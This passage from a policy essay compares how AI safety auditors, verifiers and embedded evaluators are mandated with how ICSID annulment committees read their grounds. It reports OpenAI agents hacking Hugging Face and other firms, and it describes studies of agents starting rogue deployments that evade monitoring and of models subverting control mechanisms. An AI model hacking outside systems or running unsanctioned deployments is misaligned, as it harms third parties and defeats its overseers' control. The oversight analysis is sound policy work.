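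Someone who favours a wide reading can reply that the developer must implement its framework as well as write it. If officers approve safeguards without looking at any evidence, they have not reviewed whether the safeguards are adequate, even if the minutes record a review. To recognise an empty review, the auditor must know what a serious one would have considered, and it can hardly know that without forming some view of the safeguards.

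A framework may also promise a result, such as "We will release a model only if its safeguards are adequate." The auditor then has to consider whether the safeguards are adequate to tell whether the developer complied. If the framework instead says, "We will release a model only if our safety officer finds its safeguards adequate," a genuine finding by the officer is enough. The two promises would usually lead to much the same conduct, but the second keeps the auditor from judging the safeguards themselves, so a developer's lawyers will probably prefer it. The developer can switch from one to the other as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

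The narrow reading therefore fits the Act better where a framework promises only a process. Even then, the auditor must be free to reject a sham review, which means checking the developer's reasons to some extent as well as its steps. Where a framework promises adequate safeguards, the auditor has to judge whether they are adequate. This does not widen the mandate, because the Act makes the developer's promises part of it. These conclusions are inferences from the clause's wording, and no court or state agency appears to have ruled on it.

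A developer may also try to control the interpretation of its framework. Anthropic's policy lets the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer resolve unintentional ambiguities. The Act does not settle whether an auditor must accept their interpretation as part of the framework or can treat the meaning of a legally required document as a question for the courts.

The ban on false statements is a stronger argument for judging substance than the adequacy clause. Section 10 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The audit covers compliance with the whole section, so on a literal reading the auditor must check such statements too. Suppose the developer in the invented example announces that its model falls below the threshold for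 dangerous hacking ability. An auditor who knows about the 23% result then has to review the announcement for reasonableness, asking whether it was false and, if so, whether the developer could reasonably have believed it. A cautious auditor might answer that the Attorney General polices false statements, and that the required contents of the report concern policies, processes and controls. But the audit clause makes no exception for this ban, so an auditor who ignored it might be doing less than the law requires.

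The Act also allows developers to comply through a designated federal law if that law requires equivalent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". That phrase is probably too loose to define the scope of the Illinois audit. It sounds wider than an audit of compliance, but the detailed duty to report incidents is in section 15, which the Illinois auditor does not review.

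### California: rules for reviewers before a duty to be reviewed

California began by regulating reviewers, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the verification organisations can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk, while the auditors assess compliance with state law.

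The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, adds that verification organisations will recommend ways to address the risks they identify. Illinois auditors may recommend only ways to improve compliance. Neither California law appears to oblige a frontier developer to undergo a review. The order sought advice on whether to require large developers to host verification organisations in their laboratories, and whether to require independent verification of their frameworks and risk assessments, which suggests that the new laws did not already impose those duties.

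The order gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish application requirements, procedures and criteria for verification organisations. There is a second deadline of 1 December 2027 for the auditor registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The order does not address the contents of reports or any effect of verification on a developer's liability. If the agency writes wide criteria within the powers the legislature gave it, reviewers who apply them will not be widening their own mandate.

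The agency prepared *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with the state's emergency services office and the outside experts Newsom convened, and published it on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order had raised the possibility that a verification organisation would itself decide which standards were adequate for checking a developer's documents. The report recommends instead that the state set baseline standards and that licensed verification organisations turn them into testing procedures. The state would then have the formal power to decide how safe is safe enough. The organisations would keep some of that power in practice, because writing a test for a vague standard involves deciding much of what the standard means.

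The report also recommends that verification organisations give regulators their unredacted findings, which the Illinois Act does not require of auditors. The state would license the organisations and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Officials might also assign evaluations to them, so developers would no longer choose their own reviewers. Rif Saurous of METR gave a reason for this at a California Senate hearing in October, when he said auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. That pressure encourages auditors to under-reach, and a ban on financial interests does not remove it, because a reviewer who owns no shares in a developer may still want its next contract.

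These recommendations are not binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If California adopts the recommendations, its legislature will have openly decided to extend compulsory review to substance, much as Anthropic openly decided to do with its outside reviews.

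### The FRONTIER Act: compliance and adequacy as separate questions

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the federal bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was referred to House committees on 23 July. In early September it was still pending before the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would assign compliance and adequacy to different reviewers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. Much of the audit clause matches the Illinois text word for word, including "substantially complied" and "material deviations". But the auditor would check compliance only with the developer's framework, not the whole section, so the audit would not cover the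 ban on false statements. The required contents of a framework also omit the word "adequacy". The developer must instead describe how it reviews test results and mitigation when it decides whether to deploy a model. A compliance auditor would therefore have less reason to judge safeguards than its counterpart in Illinois, though it would have better access, since the developer must open its personnel and systems to the auditor as well as its records. A developer could still bring adequacy into the audit by promising it in the framework.

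Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period would also need a licensed independent verification organisation. It would continuously assess whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation were adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. This is adequacy review, which is wider than any of the four standards in the invented example. A verifier could find that the developer had fully followed its framework but that the framework was too lax.

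Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, describes the verifier's task as judging whether a framework would be adequate if the developer followed it properly. But the bill also requires the verifier to judge how the developer monitors and mitigates the risks it detects.

The definition leaves much to the verifier's judgment. Suppose a verifier estimates a 1% chance that a model will cause $1 trillion in damage, and anticipates $50 billion in benefits. The model passes because the expected damage is only $10 billion. This is true even if the developer could have halved the risk for $1 million, since the definition does not require every worthwhile safeguard. If another verifier estimates the chance at 6%, the expected damage is $60 billion and the same model fails. The definition does not prescribe this calculation, or specify whose benefits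 count, over what period, or how to weigh money against deaths.

A verifier with this mandate is supposed to consider the merits, but it could still drift into other subjects. The bill limits catastrophic risk to much the same kinds of incident as California's SB 53 does, so a verifier that reported a "deficiency" because a model might put people out of work would exceed its mandate. Each verifier must also submit a plan of its benchmarks and methods before the government licenses it, which gives officials a second document to check its reports against.

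The licensing rules would give verifiers a reason to be strict. The government must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of mitigation, unless the verifier shows that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to carry out. No ground for revocation clearly covers needless criticism. But the developer hires the verifier, as in Illinois. The bill also largely protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their wilful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. This removes another reason to be strict, because the people most likely to sue would be victims of a danger the verifier missed.

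The verifier must send a report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe its response to any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. The Under Secretary must issue rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill's verification section does not itself require the developer to make the corrections. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may suspend or restrict the model only after making a separate determination.

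If Congress passes the bill, the Illinois audit might never take place. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in several areas, including third-party auditing and independent verification, and names the Illinois Act among the laws the clause targets. The federal compliance audit would keep most of the Illinois wording.

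The mandates below differ widely in their grounds, but developers choose the reviewer under all of them. The entries on who appoints and pays reviewers in California are inferred from recommendations to change the appointment system and add a surcharge to the fees developers pay.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
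| Ground | Breach of section 10, which includes the duty to follow the framework | Safety risks (SB 813); breach of state law (AB 1405) | Breach of the developer's framework | Inadequate framework, governance, monitoring or mitigation |
| Standard | Substantial compliance; material deviations | State criteria for verification organisations due by May 2027 | Substantial compliance; material deviations | Anticipated benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
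| Appointer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed organisations |
| Payer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, by implication |
| Remedy | Recommendations on compliance; the Attorney General may seek penalties for breaches | Recommendations on safety risks (SB 813) | Recommendations on compliance; federal or participating state attorneys general may seek penalties for breaches | Recommended corrections; referral to the Secretary of Commerce if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
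| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Not addressed in the executive order | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days; officials may challenge redactions |

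## Outside evaluators under voluntary commitments

The Illinois audits begin in 2028 at the earliest, and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. For now, outside reviewers of American frontier developers work under the companies' promises and negotiated contracts. The contracts often limit what reviewers may see or publish more tightly than the questions they may ask.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no legal force, as the National Law Review explains, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets out four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment. An internal team checks whether those controls work as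 intended and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection mechanisms work as intended. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and ensures that the company addresses the problems.

The scope of the external auditor's seemingly narrow question depends on the purpose of each control. One control in the invented example is the hacking test, which worked if its purpose was to produce a score before release. If it was meant to catch every model with dangerous hacking ability, the reviewer's 23% suggests that it failed, and the auditor has to consider evidence about the model as well as the paperwork. The Accord's wording favours the wider reading, because it calls for controls designed to ensure that the technology behaves as intended. Even then, the auditor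 would have no obvious ground for objecting that the 20% threshold was too lax, since the developer chose it deliberately.

An Illinois auditor can compare a developer's conduct with a published framework, but the Accord does not tie the external audit to one. A developer that never wrote down a control's purpose could therefore choose a modest purpose after seeing the results. The Accord also does not specify who counts as independent, what methods the auditor should use, or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

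### METR's assessment of four companies

METR had already worked under more specific terms in its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment could withstand security and monitoring. METR appears to have set the question itself, though it worked out the process with the companies' staff.

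METR assessed each company's internal use of AI. It did not assess whether a particular model was fit for release or how outsiders might misuse released models, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

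METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but they had no right to approve the report. The companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so readers must trust METR's judgement of what was relevant.

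Until a company approved the release of its information, it could also leave the pilot without public notice. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its work. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Omitting claims it could not defend is ordinary caution, but accepting redactions it would otherwise have contested is closer to under-reach, even if, as METR maintains, its conclusions still stand.

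### The OpenAI investigation and the dismissals

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into several companies, including Hugging Face, a software company. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, to examine its internal records of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI appears to have agreed to the investigation voluntarily, without an order from a regulator. It is less clear who wrote the investigators' questions or whether OpenAI could have blocked publication.

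On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Evaluators had been asking for similar access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider cannot assess by testing the model alone.

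About three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

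OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It also claimed to have found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter, but did not say what it was. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the alleged breach involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

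Under both accounts, contact with outside evaluators may have played a part. The accounts differ on whether that contact broke the rules and whether the rules were the real reason, and the published evidence does not settle either point. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not cut METR off, since it included METR among the evaluators it announced in November. The researchers' other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to talk to outsiders, is harder to check. If colleagues did become afraid, evaluators would learn less even with unchanged mandates.

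### What the embedded evaluators may see

In mid-September, Anthropic announced its first embedded partnership, which was to give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out that Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company, but it is unclear whether that rule covers embedded evaluators.

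On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the work as support for its commitments under the Accord. The four mandates differ considerably.

Apollo Research is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last is close to the Accord's question about detection mechanisms, while the first goes further and concerns the models' incentives.

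Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will start a six-week pilot in early December to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception. METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access.

Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked much like contract work.

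Mowshowitz thinks these agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, but not Altman's promise. The published terms support his view. The Accord requires no particular level of access, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

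Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can propose others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

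In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. The limit on talking to employees matters more after the October dismissals, because an employee with a concern must now either be on OpenAI's list or accept that the company will learn they approached an evaluator.

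### Who controls the report

OpenAI used to have more formal control over what evaluators published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from earlier contracts that required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their work and to keep the contract terms confidential. By November 2026, Transluce had editorial control of its report and could publish the main terms of its agreement. OpenAI can still request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

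Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but one earlier restriction still applies: it cannot publish results about such models. If Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, the board committee will learn about them but the public will not.

Apollo may publish its own conclusions, and OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee says that a monitoring system missed a week of internal use, but OpenAI will not confirm this and Apollo cannot find the records, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control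 over evidence that a financial auditor would expect to assess independently.

In public, the developers favour giving evaluators more freedom than this. According to an opinion column in Financial Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. The columnist would let a company correct errors, add evidence and identify security risks, but leave the conclusions to the evaluator. Where publication might cause harm, an independent security expert would decide what to withhold. This arrangement is better than a company veto, because a company that asks for a redaction on security grounds may also be embarrassed by the passage, and nobody else can easily tell which reason prevailed.

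### Narrowed without drifting

When a developer promises outside evaluators employee-like access, it specifies what they can see but not which questions they will investigate. If it also lets them choose the questions, their mandate has no set limit for them to exceed.

OpenAI's contracts are not that open-ended, so evaluators could still drift beyond their limits. METR can follow any lead within the chosen training run, but it would exceed its mandate if it assessed another run without agreement. Apollo would exceed its mandate if it criticised a release decision for reasons unrelated to subversion. At present, these evaluators seem much more likely to do too little than too much. An evaluator may be allowed to ask whether a model is safe, but if it sees only selected test results, it can only draw conclusions about those results.

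To detect this kind of narrowing, a reader needs to know what the evaluator requested and did not get. Comparing the mandate with the report is not enough, because every finding may fall within the mandate. Transluce has promised to publish its requests for further access, OpenAI's decisions on them and their effect on its conclusions. METR's four-company report contained less of this information, because METR disclosed only the redactions it considered highly relevant.

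### Whether payment makes auditors lenient

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that auditors who compete for developers' business will apply the minimum rules the government sets and offer speed and low cost. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings were years away. Scholl doubts that AI developers' customers would insist on strict audits, because they would not bear all the harm from a catastrophe and some might take light scrutiny as a sign that the developer was focused on features.

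Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, favours licensed verifiers. As under the FRONTIER Act, they could lose their licences if they failed to ensure the safety outcomes the government had set. Scholl replies that the rating agencies had government certification too. Auditors can also lose their reputations, as Arthur Andersen did after its client Enron collapsed, but Scholl thinks governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms.

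OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, on the grounds that the field should be well funded, and it never makes payment depend on the results. That prevents it from buying a particular finding, but assessors may still want to please it to win another contract.

At least one evaluation already appears to have been rushed, although this does not show that payment was the cause. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power, and called for laws that require outside evaluations and set their extent.

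Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and controls its access. METR takes no payment from AI companies beyond access to non-public models and subsidised computing, but it has disclosed that these give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Even an evaluator that raises its money elsewhere can get access to an unreleased model only from the developer.

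Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. California's advisers seem willing to accept some loss of competition, since they have suggested that officials might assign evaluations.

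## How ICSID annulment committees read their five grounds

AI evaluators have not worked under their new contracts long enough to show whether narrow mandates widen with use. ICSID annulment committees have worked for decades under five grounds for annulling an award, which have not changed since the ICSID Convention, the treaty that created the centre, came into force in 1966. Committees have still disagreed about what the grounds allow, and some have annulled awards for what looked very much like mistakes of law. Each committee has three members and sits for a single case, and no higher body can settle disagreements between committees.

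### What the drafters voted down

Article 52(1) of the Convention allows a committee to annul an award on these grounds:

- improper constitution of the tribunal
- manifest excess of powers by the tribunal
- corruption on the part of a tribunal member
- a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure
- failure of the award to state the reasons on which it is based

ICSID's *Updated Background Paper on Annulment* (2024) traces this list to a draft convention on disputes between states, which the UN's International Law Commission wrote in 1953. The Commission wanted awards to be final, but also wanted a remedy for flagrant injustice and for tribunals that exceeded their jurisdiction. It debated whether misapplying the law should be a ground for annulment and decided, for the sake of finality, to leave most of the grounds undefined.

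World Bank staff copied the Commission's text into their own draft in 1963, and commented that the procedure was not an appeal and did not require a committee to consider the merits. When legal experts from many countries discussed the draft, a German expert feared that annulment would frustrate awards and proposed that an excess of powers should have to be "manifest". Opponents later tried to remove the word and lost by 23 votes to 11. A proposal to add a ground for "manifestly incorrect application of the law" also lost, by 17 votes to 8. Aron Broches, the World Bank's general counsel, who chaired the meetings, told the experts that mistakes of law and fact were an inherent risk of any arbitration and that the draft provided no appeal against them.

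The drafters clearly meant to exclude errors of law, even bad ones. But they also accepted a Lebanese expert's point that a tribunal breaks the agreement that gives it its powers if it applies one country's law when the parties agreed on another's. Broches confirmed that this could be an excess of powers. So a tribunal exceeds its powers if it decides a case under French law when the parties chose Swiss law, but not if it merely misunderstands Swiss law. A case is harder to classify when the tribunal names the right law but uses it so little that a committee doubts whether the tribunal applied it at all.

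Failure to state reasons began as an example of a serious breach of procedure and became a separate ground in 1964. It does not require the reasons to be good. But unlike the grounds on powers and procedure, it has no qualifying word such as "manifest" or "serious", so it does not limit annulment to serious failures.

### Klöckner and Amco: from the law to its provisions

An ICSID committee first annulled an award in *Klöckner v. Cameroon* (1985). Klöckner, a German company, had built a fertiliser factory for a joint venture with the government and claimed the unpaid part of the price. The tribunal rejected the claim because Klöckner had not been frank with its partner. The committee annulled the whole award, partly because, as Wang recounts, the tribunal had relied on a broad principle without citing legal authority for it.

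The committee could make that objection without deciding whether Klöckner owed its partner a duty of frankness, so it was not openly reviewing the merits. But the drafters were concerned with which law the tribunal had applied, while the committee examined how well the tribunal had explained its legal reasoning. A tribunal could therefore apply the right law and still fail the committee's test.

The same committee read the ground on reasons widely. It held that two truly contradictory reasons cancel each other out, leaving the award without reasons. The legal scholar Michael Reisman criticised the committee's approach as a "hair trigger", because even a slight defect could automatically lead to annulment. The committee was more restrained on jurisdiction. It criticised the tribunal for accepting the case but refused to annul on that point, because the tribunal's answers were "tenable and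 not arbitrary" (Kaufmann-Kohler, *Annulment of ICSID Awards in Contract and Treaty Arbitrations*, 2004).

A year later, the committee in *Amco v. Indonesia* (1986) went further. Indonesia had cancelled the investment licence of Amco, a foreign company with a hotel project, partly because Amco had invested too little. The tribunal found that Amco had invested about $2.5 million in accordance with Indonesian law, and that the cancellation was unlawful. The committee first said it would check only whether the tribunal had applied Indonesian law, not whether it had understood that law correctly. But it then recalculated the investment. It read Indonesian law as counting only foreign capital registered with the central bank, and Amco had registered only $983,992 by 1977.

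The tribunal had quoted the Indonesian investment law in its award, so it knew which law to apply. The committee nevertheless held that the tribunal had missed the importance of registration, had therefore failed to apply "the relevant provisions" of Indonesian law, and had manifestly exceeded its powers. The drafters had been concerned with a tribunal that failed to apply the chosen law. If a committee instead asks whether the tribunal applied each relevant provision, almost any legal mistake will count as a failure to apply the law, because a tribunal that misreads a provision has in a sense not applied it.

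The committee also used the ground on reasons against the same calculation. The tribunal knew that loans did not count as investment but had apparently included a $1 million loan. The committee treated this as a contradiction and therefore a failure to state reasons, whereas an appeal court would have called it an error.

*Rabid Redux*, a 2012 article by Friedland and Brumpton that accuses several committees of abusing their powers, raises another objection. The tribunal had also held that Indonesia cancelled the licence without due process, and that this made the cancellation unlawful whatever Amco had invested. On that reasoning, the amount invested could not have changed the finding that Indonesia acted unlawfully. The committee avoided this problem by reading the award as not really treating the lack of due process as an independent reason. Friedland and Brumpton are hostile critics,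 but the passages they quote from the decision support their objection in Amco.

### MINE and Mitchell: when reasons have to be good

The next important decision, *MINE v. Guinea* (1989), narrowed the doctrine, though the committee still annulled part of the award. The tribunal had found that Guinea broke a contract to ship bauxite and had awarded damages to the company MINE. The committee held that an award only has to let the reader follow the tribunal's reasoning from one point to the next, even if the reasoning contains mistakes. It refused to ask whether reasons were adequate because, as Kaufmann-Kohler quotes it, that question "almost inevitably" draws a committee into the substance of the decision.

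The committee left Guinea's liability in place but annulled the damages. The tribunal had rejected MINE's own calculations as too hypothetical and then relied on a hypothetical calculation itself, and the committee thought no reader could follow that reasoning. The committee could make this objection without knowing the right amount of damages, because it concerned the tribunal's consistency. But a reader who disagrees with a conclusion will find its reasoning harder to follow, so a committee can easily move from judging whether reasoning is clear to judging whether it is correct.

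Later committees developed the test in different directions. The committee in *Vivendi v. Argentina* (2002) would annul only if the award gave essentially no rationale for a point the decision depended on. The committee in *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* (2002) held that it could supply missing reasons itself if it knew the dispute well enough. Kaufmann-Kohler prefers the second approach, because a new tribunal would probably reach the same result after more time and expense. That is sensible, but it requires the committee to form a view of the merits, as the *Amco* committee did when it supplied missing reasons. The *Wena* approach protects awards by letting committees look more deeply into them. A study that counted only annulments would miss this drift, because the awards stand.

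In *Mitchell v. Congo* (2006), the committee reviewed the substance of the tribunal's decision, which the *MINE* committee had tried to avoid doing. Patrick Mitchell, an American lawyer, had won compensation after the Congolese authorities seized his law firm's offices in Kinshasa. ICSID tribunals can hear only disputes that arise from an investment, and the tribunal had accepted that the firm was an investment. The committee thought that an investment had to contribute to the host country's economic development, and that the tribunal had not explained how the firm did so. It annulled the whole award for failure to state reasons and for manifest excess of powers.

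The *Mitchell* committee treated reasons as absent if their inadequacy seriously affected the coherence of the reasoning. Whether the tribunal had explained enough depended on what counts as an investment. A sentence or two would have been enough if any business that a foreigner runs for profit qualifies. The committee found a gap only because it relied on its own view, which is disputed, that an investment must also help the country develop.

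### Obvious, serious, or both

The *Mitchell* committee also defined a manifest excess of powers very strictly, as one identifiable with certainty and without elaborate analysis. It then found such an excess in the tribunal's reading of "investment", even though arbitrators disagree about what that term means. The Convention's drafters had voted to keep the word "manifestly" without debating its meaning.

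Most committees have taken "manifest" to mean obvious. The *Wena* committee required the excess to be self-evident rather than the product of elaborate interpretation. Others have asked whether the excess was serious or affected the result, as the *Vivendi* committee did when a tribunal failed to exercise its jurisdiction. The committee in *Soufraki v. United Arab Emirates* (2007) required the excess to be both obvious and serious.

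A committee looking for an obvious excess reads the award and stops if finding one would require deeper analysis. A committee looking for a serious excess must work out how the case would have ended without it, which usually involves the merits. Annulment is therefore harder when an excess must be serious as well as obvious, as in *Soufraki*, than when it must only be obvious. It is easier when the excess must only be serious, because a committee may then search for as long as it likes and annul because of the consequences.

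A committee that reads "manifest" as "obvious" can still examine an award at length. According to ICSID, one committee held in 2015 that proving an excess of powers might take extensive argument, and another held in 2021 that a superficial reading of an award was not enough to tell whether an excess was manifest. Most committees have kept the requirement for jurisdiction too. Kaufmann-Kohler would drop it there, because a tribunal either has jurisdiction or does not. That is true, but the right answer may not be obvious.

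### CMS: an error the committee could not correct

Three disputes about Argentina's economic collapse are the best comparison, because all three committees faced nearly the same legal question. In January 2002, Argentina passed an emergency law that converted gas companies' dollar tariffs into pesos. American investors, including CMS, Sempra and Enron, brought claims under a 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina.

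Argentina relied on two defences. Article XI of the treaty allows a state to take measures necessary for purposes such as public order and its essential security. Customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty, also recognises a defence of necessity under strict conditions, set out in Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Among other things, the measure must be "the only way" for the state to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. All three tribunals read the conditions of Article 25 into Article XI, found that Argentina did not meet them, and rejected both defences.

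The committee in *CMS v. Argentina* (2007) thought the tribunal was wrong to assume that the defence in Article XI of the treaty matched necessity under customary law. A measure that falls under Article XI does not breach the treaty, whereas necessity excuses a breach and has different conditions. Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra* notes that the committee found the tribunal had failed to examine whether Argentina met the conditions of Article XI itself.

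The committee added that an appeal court would have had to reconsider the award because of this error. But Article 52 did not let the committee act as an appeal court and replace the tribunal's view of the law with its own. The tribunal had applied Article XI, although "cryptically and defectively", as quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), so the committee found no manifest excess of powers. It did annul, for lack of reasons, a separate finding on the treaty's "umbrella clause", which requires each state to keep its promises about investments. Argentina still had to pay the damages because they also rested on another breach.

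The *CMS* committee's ruling thus stayed within its mandate, but its comments may not have. ASIL points out that the committee chose to make a range of targeted criticisms despite its limited powers. Some criticism was unavoidable, because the committee had to describe how the tribunal had treated Article XI in order to decide whether the tribunal had misapplied the article or failed to apply it. But the committee did not need to say what an appeal court would have done.

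According to ICSID, nothing in the Convention expressly forbids a committee to give its opinion on any issue in an award, though several committees have held that they should not discuss points unnecessary to their decision. If a committee does not point out a clear error, later tribunals may repeat it, and ICSID has no appeal court to correct them. Friedland and Brumpton worry more about the parties to the case, because a state may be less willing to pay a large award after a committee has publicly criticized it in detail, even though the award remains binding. Both concerns are reasonable, so a mandate should say whether the reviewer may comment on matters it cannot decide.

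### Sempra and Enron: the same defence, two annulments

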